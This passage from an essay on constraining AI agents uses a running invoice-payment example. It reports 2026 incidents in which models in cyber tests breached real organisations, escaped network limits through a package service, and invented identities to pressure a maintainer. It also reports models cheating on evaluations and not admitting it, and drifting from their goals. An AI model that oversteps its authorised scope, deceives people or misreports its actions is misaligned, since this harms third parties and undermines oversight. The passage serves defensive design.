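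If the bank applies the £60,000 cap to the account itself, the cap covers both routes combined, so the exposure falls to £60,000. But the bank cannot compare payments with invoices, so someone using the old key could still pay a stranger up to the cap. The firm needs to set the cap at the bank, run the invoice check in the harness, and cancel the old key.

### Limits left in the prompt

Developers often leave a limit in the prompt even when a program could apply it. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, examined 40 popular open-source agent systems. They found 496 places where a program calls a language model and acts on its reply, and extracted 5,017 constraints that developers had placed on those calls. They sorted the constraints by strength:

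- A *prompt-only* constraint asks the model to comply, and no program checks that it did.
- A *code-checked* constraint makes the program test the value and reject or repair a bad one.
- A *capability-bound* constraint gives the model no means of breaking it, for example because the developer never offered it the tool.

Programs enforced 78% of the constraints, nearly all through code checks. Only 7.6% of all constraints were capability-bound. Among constraints on the request itself, such as instructions and required formats, 67% were prompt-only. No program could enforce some of these, such as a request to reason carefully. But 268 constraints across 27 systems appeared only in the prompt, although code could have checked them in every case. For example, the prompt in TradingAgents, a financial analysis system, specifies at most eight market indicators with exact names, but the system's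 code checks only that the reply contains a tool call. Not all 268 gaps are dangerous, since a ninth indicator would do little harm and many of the constraints concern the form of an answer rather than an action.

The 78% also covers only constraints that developers thought of. To look for missing ones, Weng and colleagues had one language-model agent describe what each call was supposed to achieve, and a second derive the necessary constraints from that description without seeing the code. Human reviewers checked the results. The systems failed to meet 63% of the 2,699 constraints derived this way, usually because a check covered only some values or some paths through the program. Although 82% of the calls had code checks both before and after them, only 5.3% met every constraint. Programs often checked that a reply had the right format but not that the proposed action was among those on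 offer.

Other analysts might derive somewhat different constraints. Weng and colleagues screened out 83% of the gaps as harmless, for example because a later check would stop the bad value. They traced the remaining, dangerous gaps to 60 underlying faults and triggered 38 of them, most with a real model. Small code changes stopped the original exploit in all 38 cases, although 15 of the changes left some related weakness open. Of the 22 faults they could not trigger, 15 were harmless only because the model refused to produce the bad value or its provider's safety system blocked it. A firm could lose that protection by switching models, even if its own code stayed the same.

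### Checks that approve when they fail

A program can contain the right check and still fail to apply it. Gemini CLI, Google's programming agent, has an optional check that asks a model whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. Weng and colleagues found that the program approves the call if the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request to the model fails. Two later safeguards would refuse the call after an error, but this check has already turned the error into an approval.

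In Skyvern, an agent that operates web browsers, the policy program refused a forbidden click in every test run, but the code that carries out clicks never read the refusal. The invoice agent would have the same fault if the program that counts payments stopped when it reached an invoice in euros and the payment went out without being counted.

### Machines that were supposed to be offline

An agent's *stated scope* is what its instructions allow, and its *enforced scope* is what the surrounding systems allow. Incidents in 2026 showed how far the two can differ. They happened during tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. For these tests, the testers had switched off the filters that block such work in public products.

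Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company authorised its Claude models to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but set no limits on where the models could look. Only the lack of internet access could have kept them away from real systems, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the environments.

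In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name, and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. The registry's security system removed the software after about an hour. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

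The prompt made the problem worse by falsely saying that the models could reach only systems in the exercise, so they initially mistook real systems for part of it. Anthropic believes that Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. That may be right, but in all four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real system and carried on.

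Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

### The indirect route to Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, even though OpenAI had restricted their internet access. According to its technical report, OpenAI had authorised the agents to solve cybersecurity tasks in an isolated environment, where they had no direct internet access and got software packages through a shared internal service. On 9 July, an agent tried to connect to the internet directly, but network controls blocked it. The agent then exploited a flaw in the package service to get out.

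Agents looking for answers to their tasks got further into Hugging Face's systems by using weaknesses in them and credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents compromised part of its production systems. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

The rule against direct connections worked, but the agents could still reach the internet by making the service that fetched packages connect to it on their behalf. Permission to fetch packages was therefore closer to permission to browse than it looked.

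Shared and leftover credentials also gave agents access they should not have had. In June, agents had already gained administrator access to the package service, starting from a credential that many tasks shared. OpenAI removed this credential from new tasks and blocked the vulnerable paths in early July, then resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. On 19 July, agents running another internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the service's storage. They used it to create new administrator credentials, so removing the shared credential had not been enough to keep agents from gaining administrator access.

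OpenAI also had a chance to intervene earlier. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to the cyber tests, but the on-call team advised that the tests did not need to stop.

Narrow permissions limited some of the damage. One agent obtained a temporary credential belonging to a single Hugging Face machine. The credential let it read information about that machine, but the system refused its requests for wider listings and for stored secrets.

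Many of the tasks may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside the package service. An agent seems more likely to test its limits when it can't finish its task within them. If the invoice agent can't pay a supplier that has changed banks, the firm should not assume that the agent will stop trying.

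### An open connection at AISI

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which it authorised agents to attack simulated networks. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools.

According to OpenAI, whose model GPT-5.6 Sol took part, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of scope. AISI says it did not specifically tell the agents not to use the open internet or deceive people. The instructions therefore stated only part of the intended boundary, and no enforced limit restricted the agents' internet use to downloading tools.

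Across 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and invented identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

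The sandbox that separated the agents from AISI's other systems held throughout, but no agent tried to break out of it, so the runs barely tested it. AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. Monitoring like this can shorten an incident, but it can't prevent the actions that trigger an alert.

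Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI and another testing organisation disclosed further July cases on the same day. In some of these cases, the models compromised outside systems.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

AISI later tested similar behaviour in simulations, so no one was exposed to it. On 28 September, AISI reported that in these simulations GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people will install. The comparison does not measure how well an enforced limit held.

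Another test favours Astra over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. This result and the earlier one could both be accurate, since a model may respect a boundary in one kind of task and ignore it in another. A firm that loosened its limits because a new model scored well would be assuming that its own tasks resemble those in the test.

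In a separate analysis of its cyber tests, AISI reports that every model it had checked for cheating attempted it. Cheating here means taking an action that is out of scope or that the rules explicitly forbid. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked.

### Bad limits and unapplied limits

Some of these failures came from the limit itself, and others from a failure to apply it.

| What went wrong | Kind of failure | Equivalent for the invoice agent |
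|---|---|---|
| AISI allowed internet use far beyond downloading tools | The limit was too wide | The supplier list accepts any account in the country |
| OpenAI blocked direct connections but left an indirect route | The limit missed a route | The cap covers the payment tool but not the old bank key |
| Anthropic's test machines were online by mistake | Nobody applied the limit | The manager thinks the bank has a cap, but nobody set one |
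| Gemini CLI approves a call when its check fails | The program skipped the limit | The counting program stops and the payment goes out |
| OpenAI's tests continued after the June alert | Staff did not act on a warning | A clerk dismisses an alert about unusual payments |

The OpenAI breach partly belongs in both groups. The rule covered too few routes, and a flaw in the package service's software defeated its restriction on what agents could fetch.

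These two failures need different remedies. If a limit is too wide or misses a route, somebody has to rewrite it, because more testing will only confirm that it works as written. Rewriting doesn't help if nobody has applied the limit, but a test can reveal the omission. Anthropic could have discovered its error by trying to open an outside web page from the test machine before the first run.

### How often limits hold

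These cases do not show how often enforced limits work. They became public because something went wrong, and a limit that blocks a request rarely leads to a report. A success rate would be the share of all attempts to cross a limit that were blocked. The reports mention individual blocked attempts, such as the direct connection that OpenAI's network stopped, but do not give the total number of attempts.

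The reported percentages measure other things. Anthropic found its three incidents in six of 141,006 runs, but that count would exclude a run in which Claude reached the internet without breaking into anything. AISI's 10 runs out of 122 were not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity.

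The tests also differ greatly from office work, because the agents were asked to attack things and the usual safeguards were off. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the harness and prompt from its public products could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This suggests that prompts and ordinary safeguards make trouble much rarer, even though a prompt can't block a request.

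The firm can test the limit itself by trying to pay £1 to an unlisted account from the agent's machine, with the agent's credentials, by every route it knows, and checking that each attempt is refused. It should repeat the test whenever the software changes because, as OpenAI warns, gaps often appear by accident through several unrelated changes. Even if every attempt is refused, the firm may have missed a route, so it should also keep a cap at the bank.

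## When the purpose changes during the work

In the third week of October, the firm's boiler bursts. The heating company that repairs it, one of the 25 known suppliers, sends an urgent bill for £15,000, and a clerk marks it as approved. The invoice agent submits the payment, but the enforcement point blocks it because no single payment may exceed £10,000. The bill would also exceed the monthly cap of £60,000, since it would bring the month's total to £63,000 when added to the £48,000 of ordinary invoices.

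### Three reasons for the same request

The agent might be making this request for any of three reasons:

- The manager has revised the task by telling the agent to pay the boiler bill too.
- The work has revealed a new necessary step. Nobody has changed the instruction, but the bill is now one of "this month's approved supplier invoices", so the agent can't finish without paying it.
- The agent has drifted. After reading dozens of payment reminders, it is now working to stop the reminders, and the heating company sends the most.

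*Goal drift* is a gradual departure of an agent's behaviour from the purpose its principal gave it. In all three cases, the enforcement point receives the same function, payee, amount and invoice number. It could detect a revision if the manager entered it somewhere the agent cannot write. If the manager tells only the agent, the enforcement point's only evidence of the revision is the agent's report.

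Whether the firm owes the money also doesn't depend on the agent's reason for asking to pay. The bill may be genuine, it may be an error because somebody typed an extra zero on a £1,500 charge, or it may be a fraud because the company is charging for parts it never fitted. An agent can ask to pay any of these bills, whether or not it has drifted from its purpose.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes distinguishing acceptable adaptation from drift as an open problem. Both depart from the original plan, but an agent adapts when it changes its priorities after new intelligence arrives and drifts when it pursues a mistaken reading of its orders. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that drift is hard to detect while the agent is working because it builds up from actions that each look plausible.

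### Experiments on goal drift

To measure drift, researchers need a setting in which each action clearly serves or fails the goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, used a simulated investment fund for what they call the first comprehensive evaluation of drift. A language model manages the fund and is instructed either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The stocks fall into two groups, and investing in either group serves one goal and fails the other. In one setting, the model also receives emails and news articles that argue for the other goal but never directly instruct it to switch.

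They compared each agent with the same model working without this pressure. If *φ*₀ is the share of its available money that the agent puts into the right stocks without pressure, and *φ*₁ is the share with pressure, then drift through action is

max(0, *φ*₀ − *φ*₁).

An agent that invests 80% correctly without pressure and 60% with it has a drift score of 0.2. The four models tested, all from 2024, drifted when their instructions only stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding a few sentences that told the agent to pursue only its goal and ignore the other greatly reduced drift in every case.

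Arike and colleagues also tested agents that had to switch goals. The instructions told each agent to pursue profit for a while, as a means to its main goal of low emissions, and then to return to the main goal. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Agents were more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy new ones they should have avoided.

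Arike and colleagues found suggestive evidence that agents drift mainly by copying the pattern of their earlier actions. Distance from the original instruction does not seem to explain most of the drift, because most of it disappeared when they replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies.

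Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiment with newer models. Their measure is

0.5 − 0.5 × (*A* − *M*) / *T*,

where *A* is the money in the right stocks, *M* is the money in the wrong ones and *T* is the total budget. The score is 0 if all the money is in the right stocks and 1 if it is all in the wrong ones, and an agent that corrects itself can return to 0. They also gave each newer model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and had it take over.

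| Test | Kept to the right goal consistently | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| 30 steps under pressure | All the newer models | GPT-4o mini |
| Taking over from a drifted agent | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | The other newer models, to varying degrees |
| Instructions changed from profit to low emissions after 15 steps | GPT and Gemini models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning | Qwen3-235B, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without it |

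The middle row matters to any firm that passes work from one agent to another. If last month's invoice agent started paying whoever complained most, this month's agent might do the same after reading the earlier agent's log. However, most models recovered much better in a second simulation, where they prioritized patients in an emergency room, so the effect depends heavily on the setting.

The last row shows the opposite failure, in which an agent keeps to an old purpose after its principal has legitimately changed it. Menon and colleagues made the change by editing the standing instructions at the start of the text, without sending a new message, so some models may not have noticed. In another test, they left the standing goal in place and sent a message that contradicted it, and several models followed the message. A manager who revises a task should therefore tell the agent explicitly,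 although a forged message might redirect the agent just as well.

### Drift towards other values

An agent may also drift because it gives more weight to another value. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 on a series of 12 programming tasks, with one rule that favoured one value over another. For example, one rule required the agent to send user records to an internal system without removing names, because other teams needed the full data. In some runs, the code included comments with arguments for breaking the rule. Each agent did ten runs for each combination of rule and pressure. A program checked whether the agent had broken the rule in each task by searching its code for a telltale setting, such as `anonymize=True`.

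GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 broke rules much more readily when the comments appealed to privacy or security than when they appealed to usefulness or convenience. Under pressure to break a rule that favoured speed over security, GPT-5 mini began with no violations but broke the rule in every run by the ninth task. Haiku 4.5 almost never broke that rule. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from protecting privacy, exporting personal data despite a rule against it. Saebo and colleagues caution that the projects were small and the rules somewhat contrived, and that some violations without pressure may have been mistakes.

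Some of this may not have been drift. According to the most forceful comment, external auditors had found a critical breach of privacy law and everyone had to anonymise user data immediately. A human programmer who read that might reasonably stop and ask whether the rule still applied. Saebo and colleagues counted anonymising the data as a violation because they had decided that comments could not override the standing rule. A firm also has to decide what can change an agent's task before it can say whether the agent has drifted or has responded to a revision. For the invoice agent, it could decide that only the manager can change the task, and that nothing in an invoice or a supplier's email counts as a change.

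### Which limits hold under drift

The £60,000 cap still holds if the agent drifts, but it does not make the agent's work useful. In the trading experiments, agents could stay within their budgets and still put the money into the wrong stocks. A list of permitted stocks would have stopped those purchases. Similarly, the check on the `anonymize` setting could have blocked the forbidden code instead of only counting it.

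Refusing an agent's actions cannot correct drift that comes from failing to act. If the invoice agent neglects suppliers who don't complain, it breaks no limit on what it may do. The firm would need a separate check, such as an alert if any approved invoice is still unpaid on the 28th.

Limits written in the prompt are the least reliable kind on long tasks. An agent's harness often summarises earlier text to make room for more. Chen (2026) found in *Governance Decay* that these summaries can omit standing rules that the agent had obeyed while they were visible. Chen proposes keeping the rules outside the summary, so that the model always receives them in full. A spending cap enforced by the bank doesn't depend on the agent's text, so a summary can't remove it.

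The limits that block the most drift also block the most legitimate revisions. If the firm had allowed payments only for the 40 invoices on the original list, the agent could not have paid the heating company even £50. A limit based on the supplier list would allow the £50 payment, but it would also let a drifted agent pay listed suppliers for things the firm didn't order. Progent, described earlier, requires approval for any change that widens a policy, but the firm still needs a way to decide when to approve one.

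### Widening a limit for one payment

An agent should not be able to widen its own limits, even when the reason seems good. In *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece in Biometric Update, product manager Vivek Vuppala describes a test of an office assistant that could file requests for document access. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request form and tried to grant the access itself.

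Vuppala recommends that a confirmation cover one action on one resource, and that it expire. Applied to the boiler bill, a procedure along these lines would have five steps:

1. *Request.* The agent asks to make one payment of £15,000 to the heating company's recorded account for one named invoice. It does not ask for a higher limit.
2. *Reason.* The request states why the payment is needed and includes the invoice and the engineer's report. This is for the approver and for anyone who reviews the decision later.
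3. *Approver.* Someone with authority over this kind of spending checks the bill, for instance by calling the heating company on a number the firm already had and asking the caretaker whether the boiler works. The approver confirms with something the agent cannot produce, such as a fingerprint.
4. *Expiry.* The exception ends after one payment, or on Friday if the agent has not used it.
5. *Return.* The enforcement point goes back to the £10,000 and £60,000 limits automatically, and records that it has done so.

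The agent can help with the request and the reason, but the enforcement point should read the approved payee and amount from the approver's record, not from the agent. Vuppala also recommends rechecking, just before acting, that the request is still valid and the approver still has authority. If the heating company cancels the bill on Thursday, Wednesday's approval should no longer authorize the payment.

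The procedure asks for an exception and not a higher limit because the two expose the firm to different losses:

| Change | Maximum loss in October | Maximum loss in each later month |
|---|---|---|
| No change | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| One payment to the heating company, outside the cap | £75,000 | £60,000 |
| Limits raised to £15,000 per payment and £75,000 in total | £75,000 | £75,000 until someone lowers them |

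The exception allows the extra £15,000 to go only to the heating company, while higher limits would allow it to go to any listed supplier. If nobody lowered those limits afterwards, the firm would add £165,000 to its combined exposure over the next eleven months. The leases in elastic least privilege limit permissions in a similar way, because they end unless someone renews them.

The procedure is slower than raising the limit. If the repair company will not restore the heating until it is paid, a day's delay may be worse than the risk of raising the limit. The firm can name a second approver in advance to act when the first is away, so that urgency is not a reason to skip the check.

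### How carefully people approve requests

This procedure depends on the approver checking the request. Anthropic announced auto mode, its automatic alternative to permission prompts, in *Auto mode for Claude Code* in March 2026. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported the 93% approval rate for permission prompts mentioned earlier. By August, the rate reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) was 97%.

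If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. To find out whether people notice harmful requests, somebody has to plant one among the requests they review.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on programming tasks without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

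Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the damage. But that doesn't easily explain the drop within a session, since they had no more at stake at the start. The 89% applies to clearly dangerous commands, whereas Ji and colleagues found that auto mode missed most excessive actions when the user's request was vague about its scope.

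Independent studies also suggest that people become less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewers' early and later decisions on code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while approval of code written by people fell. Reviewers also put less effort into their comments, which suggests that justified trust does not fully explain the rise. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners about permission requests. About a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved by default. But 77% said they paid more attention to requests to write, to delete or to gain extra privileges, and 64% to requests they did not expect.

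If the survey answers are accurate, an unusual request for £15,000 should get more attention than a routine one. The request should also make clear what approving it would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 user reports of problems with agents and files, and traced 31 to prompts that showed a command without its effects. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. The request for the boiler should likewise show the approver the invoice number and how much the firm has already paid the heating company this year.

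### A study of data-sharing permissions

People also struggle to judge what a task needs. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 Americans to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools, such as a travel-booking service. For each piece of data, they could share it always, share it once, refuse once or never share it. In five questions, the assistant also asked for data the task did not need.

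When the assistant asked only for necessary data, 82.8% of participants chose "always share" at least once. This fell to 74.4% when it also asked for unnecessary data, so some people became more cautious when the assistant made mistakes. But nobody made the right choice for every piece of data, and over-sharing was more common than under-sharing. Participants shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they believed the task needed it, and refused to share it 62.5% of the time when they recognised that it was unnecessary.

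The scenarios were hypothetical, and Wu and colleagues had asked about privacy beforehand to make participants more careful. Even so, the results suggest that an approver who believes the agent's explanation will usually approve. Participants chose "always share" for 22.2% of financial data, compared with 55.6% for entertainment, which suggests that people take more care with money.

Asking people to write rules in advance may not solve this problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the day's goals. One was reading the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget. Salerno and colleagues report that rules written by the 113 participants blocked fewer excessive actions than requiring approval for each action did. Participants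 had set most of their rules to "ask", and they approved most of the excessive actions when the agent asked.

People can also supervise an agent by watching it work and interrupting when needed. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code switched on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them may have stopped reading approval prompts because they were watching the work instead. Watching would not help the finance manager much, since a payment may be hard to recover by the time anyone interrupts.

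### How exceptions become permanent

An approver who gets the same request several times has a reason to want the requests to stop. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without asking for approval, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allowed any program written in Python or JavaScript, which is almost the same as allowing any command. A user who only wanted to stop approving one harmless script may have let the agent run any script.

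Software can make the same mistake. Anthropic found that auto mode had recognised the danger in most of the dangerous actions it let through, but had wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Sometimes the user had approved a similar action earlier. If the invoice agent's approver is a model, it might approve another £15,000 bill in November because of the October boiler payment.

A system that learns from past approvals could make this worse. Wu and colleagues trained a model to predict users' decisions about sharing data with 85.1% accuracy. But such a model can correctly predict that a user will share data the task doesn't need, and participants in the study often shared too much. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, and advise designers not to treat it as a stable preference.

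Expiry limits how far exceptions can accumulate. If the firm grants *a* exceptions per month and each lasts *L* months, on average *a* × *L* are open at once. For example, the firm might grant two per month, each letting the agent pay a supplier up to £15,000 a month outside the cap until it expires.

| Arrangement | Exceptions open | Extra exposure in a month |
|---|---|---|
| No expiry, after a year | 24 | £360,000 |
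| A review every three months that removes all of them | Up to 6 | Up to £90,000 |
| Each covers one payment and expires after a week | About 0.5 on average | About £30,000 |

After a year in which no exceptions expire, the agent's worst-case exposure has risen back to £420,000, compared with £500,000 with no limits. Each exception may have been reasonable when the manager approved it.

Short expiry suits one-off needs like the boiler, but it works poorly for lasting ones. If a need lasts all year, an exception that expires every week produces 52 requests, and the evidence on prompts suggests that the approver will soon stop reading them. If the heating company starts sending a large bill every winter, the manager should openly change the ordinary limit for that supplier and set a date to review it.

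A review can turn into another routine approval, because a manager who receives a list of 24 exceptions and a button marked "keep all" will probably press it. It is safer to remove every exception that nobody gives a fresh reason to keep, and to show how often the agent has used each one. An exception that the agent hasn't used for three months is a good candidate for removal, but frequent use doesn't prove that the firm needs an exception, because the agent may have drifted.

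## When people disagree about the purpose

So far in this example, a single finance manager has decided what the invoice agent is for, but in most firms several people have a say. Suppose suppliers allow 30 days for payment and give a 2% discount on invoices paid within ten. The purchasing department and the treasurer would both say they want the agent to pay invoices properly, but they disagree about when it should pay. The purchasing department wants it to pay everything early, which would save £960 on the month's £48,000. The treasurer wants it to pay on the last day, so that the firm keeps the cash for another 20 days in case a large customer pays late.

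This purpose is contested rather than vague. A purpose is *contested* when people with a say in it give clear answers that conflict. Asking them again doesn't help, because purchasing will still say "day ten" and the treasurer "day 30". A purpose is *vague* when the person who stated it has left some cases open. For example, "this month's invoices" could mean the ones dated October or the ones due in October, and the manager can settle that in a sentence.

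If an agent mistakes a disputed purpose for a vague one, it will ask whoever typed the instruction to clarify it. That person's answer then decides the dispute, and the other side may not find out until the money has been spent.

Better arithmetic would not end the dispute either. At 4% interest, £48,000 earns only about £105 in 20 days, far less than the discounts are worth. But the treasurer wants a reserve for a bad month, and the interest does not measure the value of having one.

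### Agreeing on a cap

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that participants in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on fairly narrow reasons for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. His lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* open with a similar remark by John Stuart Mill, that people with different ultimate standards often agree on secondary ends.

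The firm's £60,000 cap can work this way. Purchasing accepts it because it covers the usual £48,000 and leaves room for some extra invoices. The treasurer accepts it because no more than £60,000 can leave the account in a month, whatever goes wrong. Neither has to concede anything about discounts or reserves, and the enforcement point can apply the cap without any information about their reasons for agreeing to it.

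People can also agree on an abstraction and disagree about the particulars. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, gives freedom of speech as an example of an abstraction that people can share while disagreeing about much else. A similar agreement to "pay invoices properly" may prevent conflict between departments, but a program cannot enforce it.

The cap still doesn't settle whether to pay on day ten or day 30, since it allows both. If the agent pays each invoice as soon as it sees it, purchasing gets its way although nobody chose that. The two departments could settle the date without agreeing on whether discounts or reserves matter more. They could adopt another specific rule, such as allowing early payment only while the account holds at least £470,000. Starting from £500,000, the agent could then pay £30,000 of invoices early and earn £600 of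 the £960 in discounts.

### Who sets the number

Every cap favours somebody, though, so departments that have agreed to have one can still repeat their old disagreement when they argue about its size. The table uses an ordinary month's bills of £48,000 and the £75,000 that suppliers billed in December in the earlier example.

| Monthly cap | Bills blocked in an ordinary month | Bills blocked in December | Worst-case exposure |
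|---|---|---|---|
| £40,000 | £8,000 | £35,000 | £40,000 |
| £60,000 | None | £15,000 | £60,000 |
| £80,000 | None | None | £80,000 |

A treasurer who sets the cap alone has a reason to choose £40,000, because purchasing would take the angry calls about a backlog that grows by £8,000 every ordinary month. Purchasing would choose £80,000, because the treasurer has to explain any large loss. Nobody consulted the suppliers, who wait for their money under the lowest cap.

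I think this objection is correct, but the cap is still useful. The departments can split the difference between £40,000 and £80,000, which they cannot do with two ideas of what "properly" means. They can also count the blocked invoices after three months and revise the number. For that to be fair, whoever sets the cap should take on some of the work its refusals create, for instance by dealing with the suppliers whose payments it blocks, so that the stricter side doesn't gain safety without sharing the burden.

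As with any incomplete contract, the firm also has to say who decides cases that neither side foresaw, such as whether a refund from a supplier should free up room for new payments.

### Purpose limitation

Data-protection law still requires an organisation to state why it is collecting personal information, and forbids it to use the information in ways incompatible with that purpose. This principle is called *purpose limitation*. A second principle, *data minimisation*, restricts the organisation to the information that the purpose requires. Both apply to the invoice agent because supplier records contain the names and bank details of self-employed people.

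The second principle depends heavily on the first. If the firm declares that the agent's purpose is "paying approved supplier invoices", the agent does not need payroll records, but almost any financial record looks necessary if the declared purpose is "managing the company's finances". A firm whose departments disagree is especially tempted to choose the broader wording, since everyone can accept it.

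In *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its 2026 report on agentic AI, the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warns that organisations may set purposes too broadly so as to cover everything an agent might do. The ICO tells them not to give agents access to information merely because it might be useful later. It also tells them to select carefully the tools and databases that an agent can reach, and compares this with least privilege. In one of its examples, a person lets an agent make purchases up to a certain amount, above which the agent has to ask.

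The people the ICO consulted disagreed about how much an agent should be able to access. Many wanted users to choose in advance which information and systems an agent may use for a specific purpose. Some suggested widening access once the agent had proved itself. Others preferred wide access from the start, because an agent with more context performs better and gives more personal results. This disagreement resembles the dispute over the cap, where people also had to weigh usefulness against exposure.

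Even with restricted access, an agent can infer sensitive facts from ordinary records. The ICO therefore asks organisations to assess whether an agent might infer information such as someone's health, even if its purpose is unrelated to health. For example, an agent could infer that an employee is having treatment from a physiotherapist's invoice that names them.

The report offers what the ICO calls "early thoughts" rather than formal guidance. The ICO announced consultations in 2026 on updated guidance about automated decision-making, and it also plans to clarify what it expects of agents while developing a code of practice. A firm should look for these later documents before relying on the report.

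### Users and operators

The disagreement can also be between the firm and the company that runs its agent. Suppose the firm rents the invoice agent from a software company, the *operator*, which writes the agent's standing instructions. The operator earns £2 for each payment the agent sends through a partner's service, so it tells the agent to prefer that service. The firm would rather use its own bank's free transfers. Both say the agent is there to pay supplier invoices, and all 40 of the month's payments reach the right suppliers in the right amounts. If the partner charges the firm £3 per payment, the operator's preference costs the firm £120 a month.

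A tool limit that permits only the bank's own payment function would prevent this, provided the firm knows to ask for it and the operator cannot remove it. The ICO doubts that members of the public could set up or maintain such controls without help, and puts much of the responsibility on suppliers. That is sensible when suppliers are just better informed, but it helps less when they profit from a loose limit.

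### Delegation receipts

If the firm complains, the operator may reply that the firm agreed to the arrangement. Often the only record of what the user authorised is a chat message or a ticked box on the operator's own system. Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, proposes a signed record that the operator cannot alter. It would work as follows:

1. The operator shows the user its instructions for the agent and the limits it proposes.
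2. The user signs a *receipt*. This lists the permitted operations, prohibitions that the operator may not override, a start and end time, and a *hash* of the operator's instructions. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and any change to the text changes the code.
3. A log that nobody can secretly edit stores the receipt with the time, before the agent starts.
4. Before each action, a program checks that the user has not revoked the receipt, that the signature is genuine, and that the action falls within the permitted time and operations and breaks no prohibition. It also computes the hash of the operator's current instructions and compares it with the one in the receipt.
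5. If any check fails, the action does not go ahead.

Nelson forbids ordinary language in the list of operations because a phrase like "manage email" could mean many things. Each entry must be a pair, such as reading and a particular mailbox. The receipt therefore records checkable limits but not the purpose. It has no dedicated field for an amount of money, so the firm would have to express its £60,000 cap as a prohibition or enforce it elsewhere.

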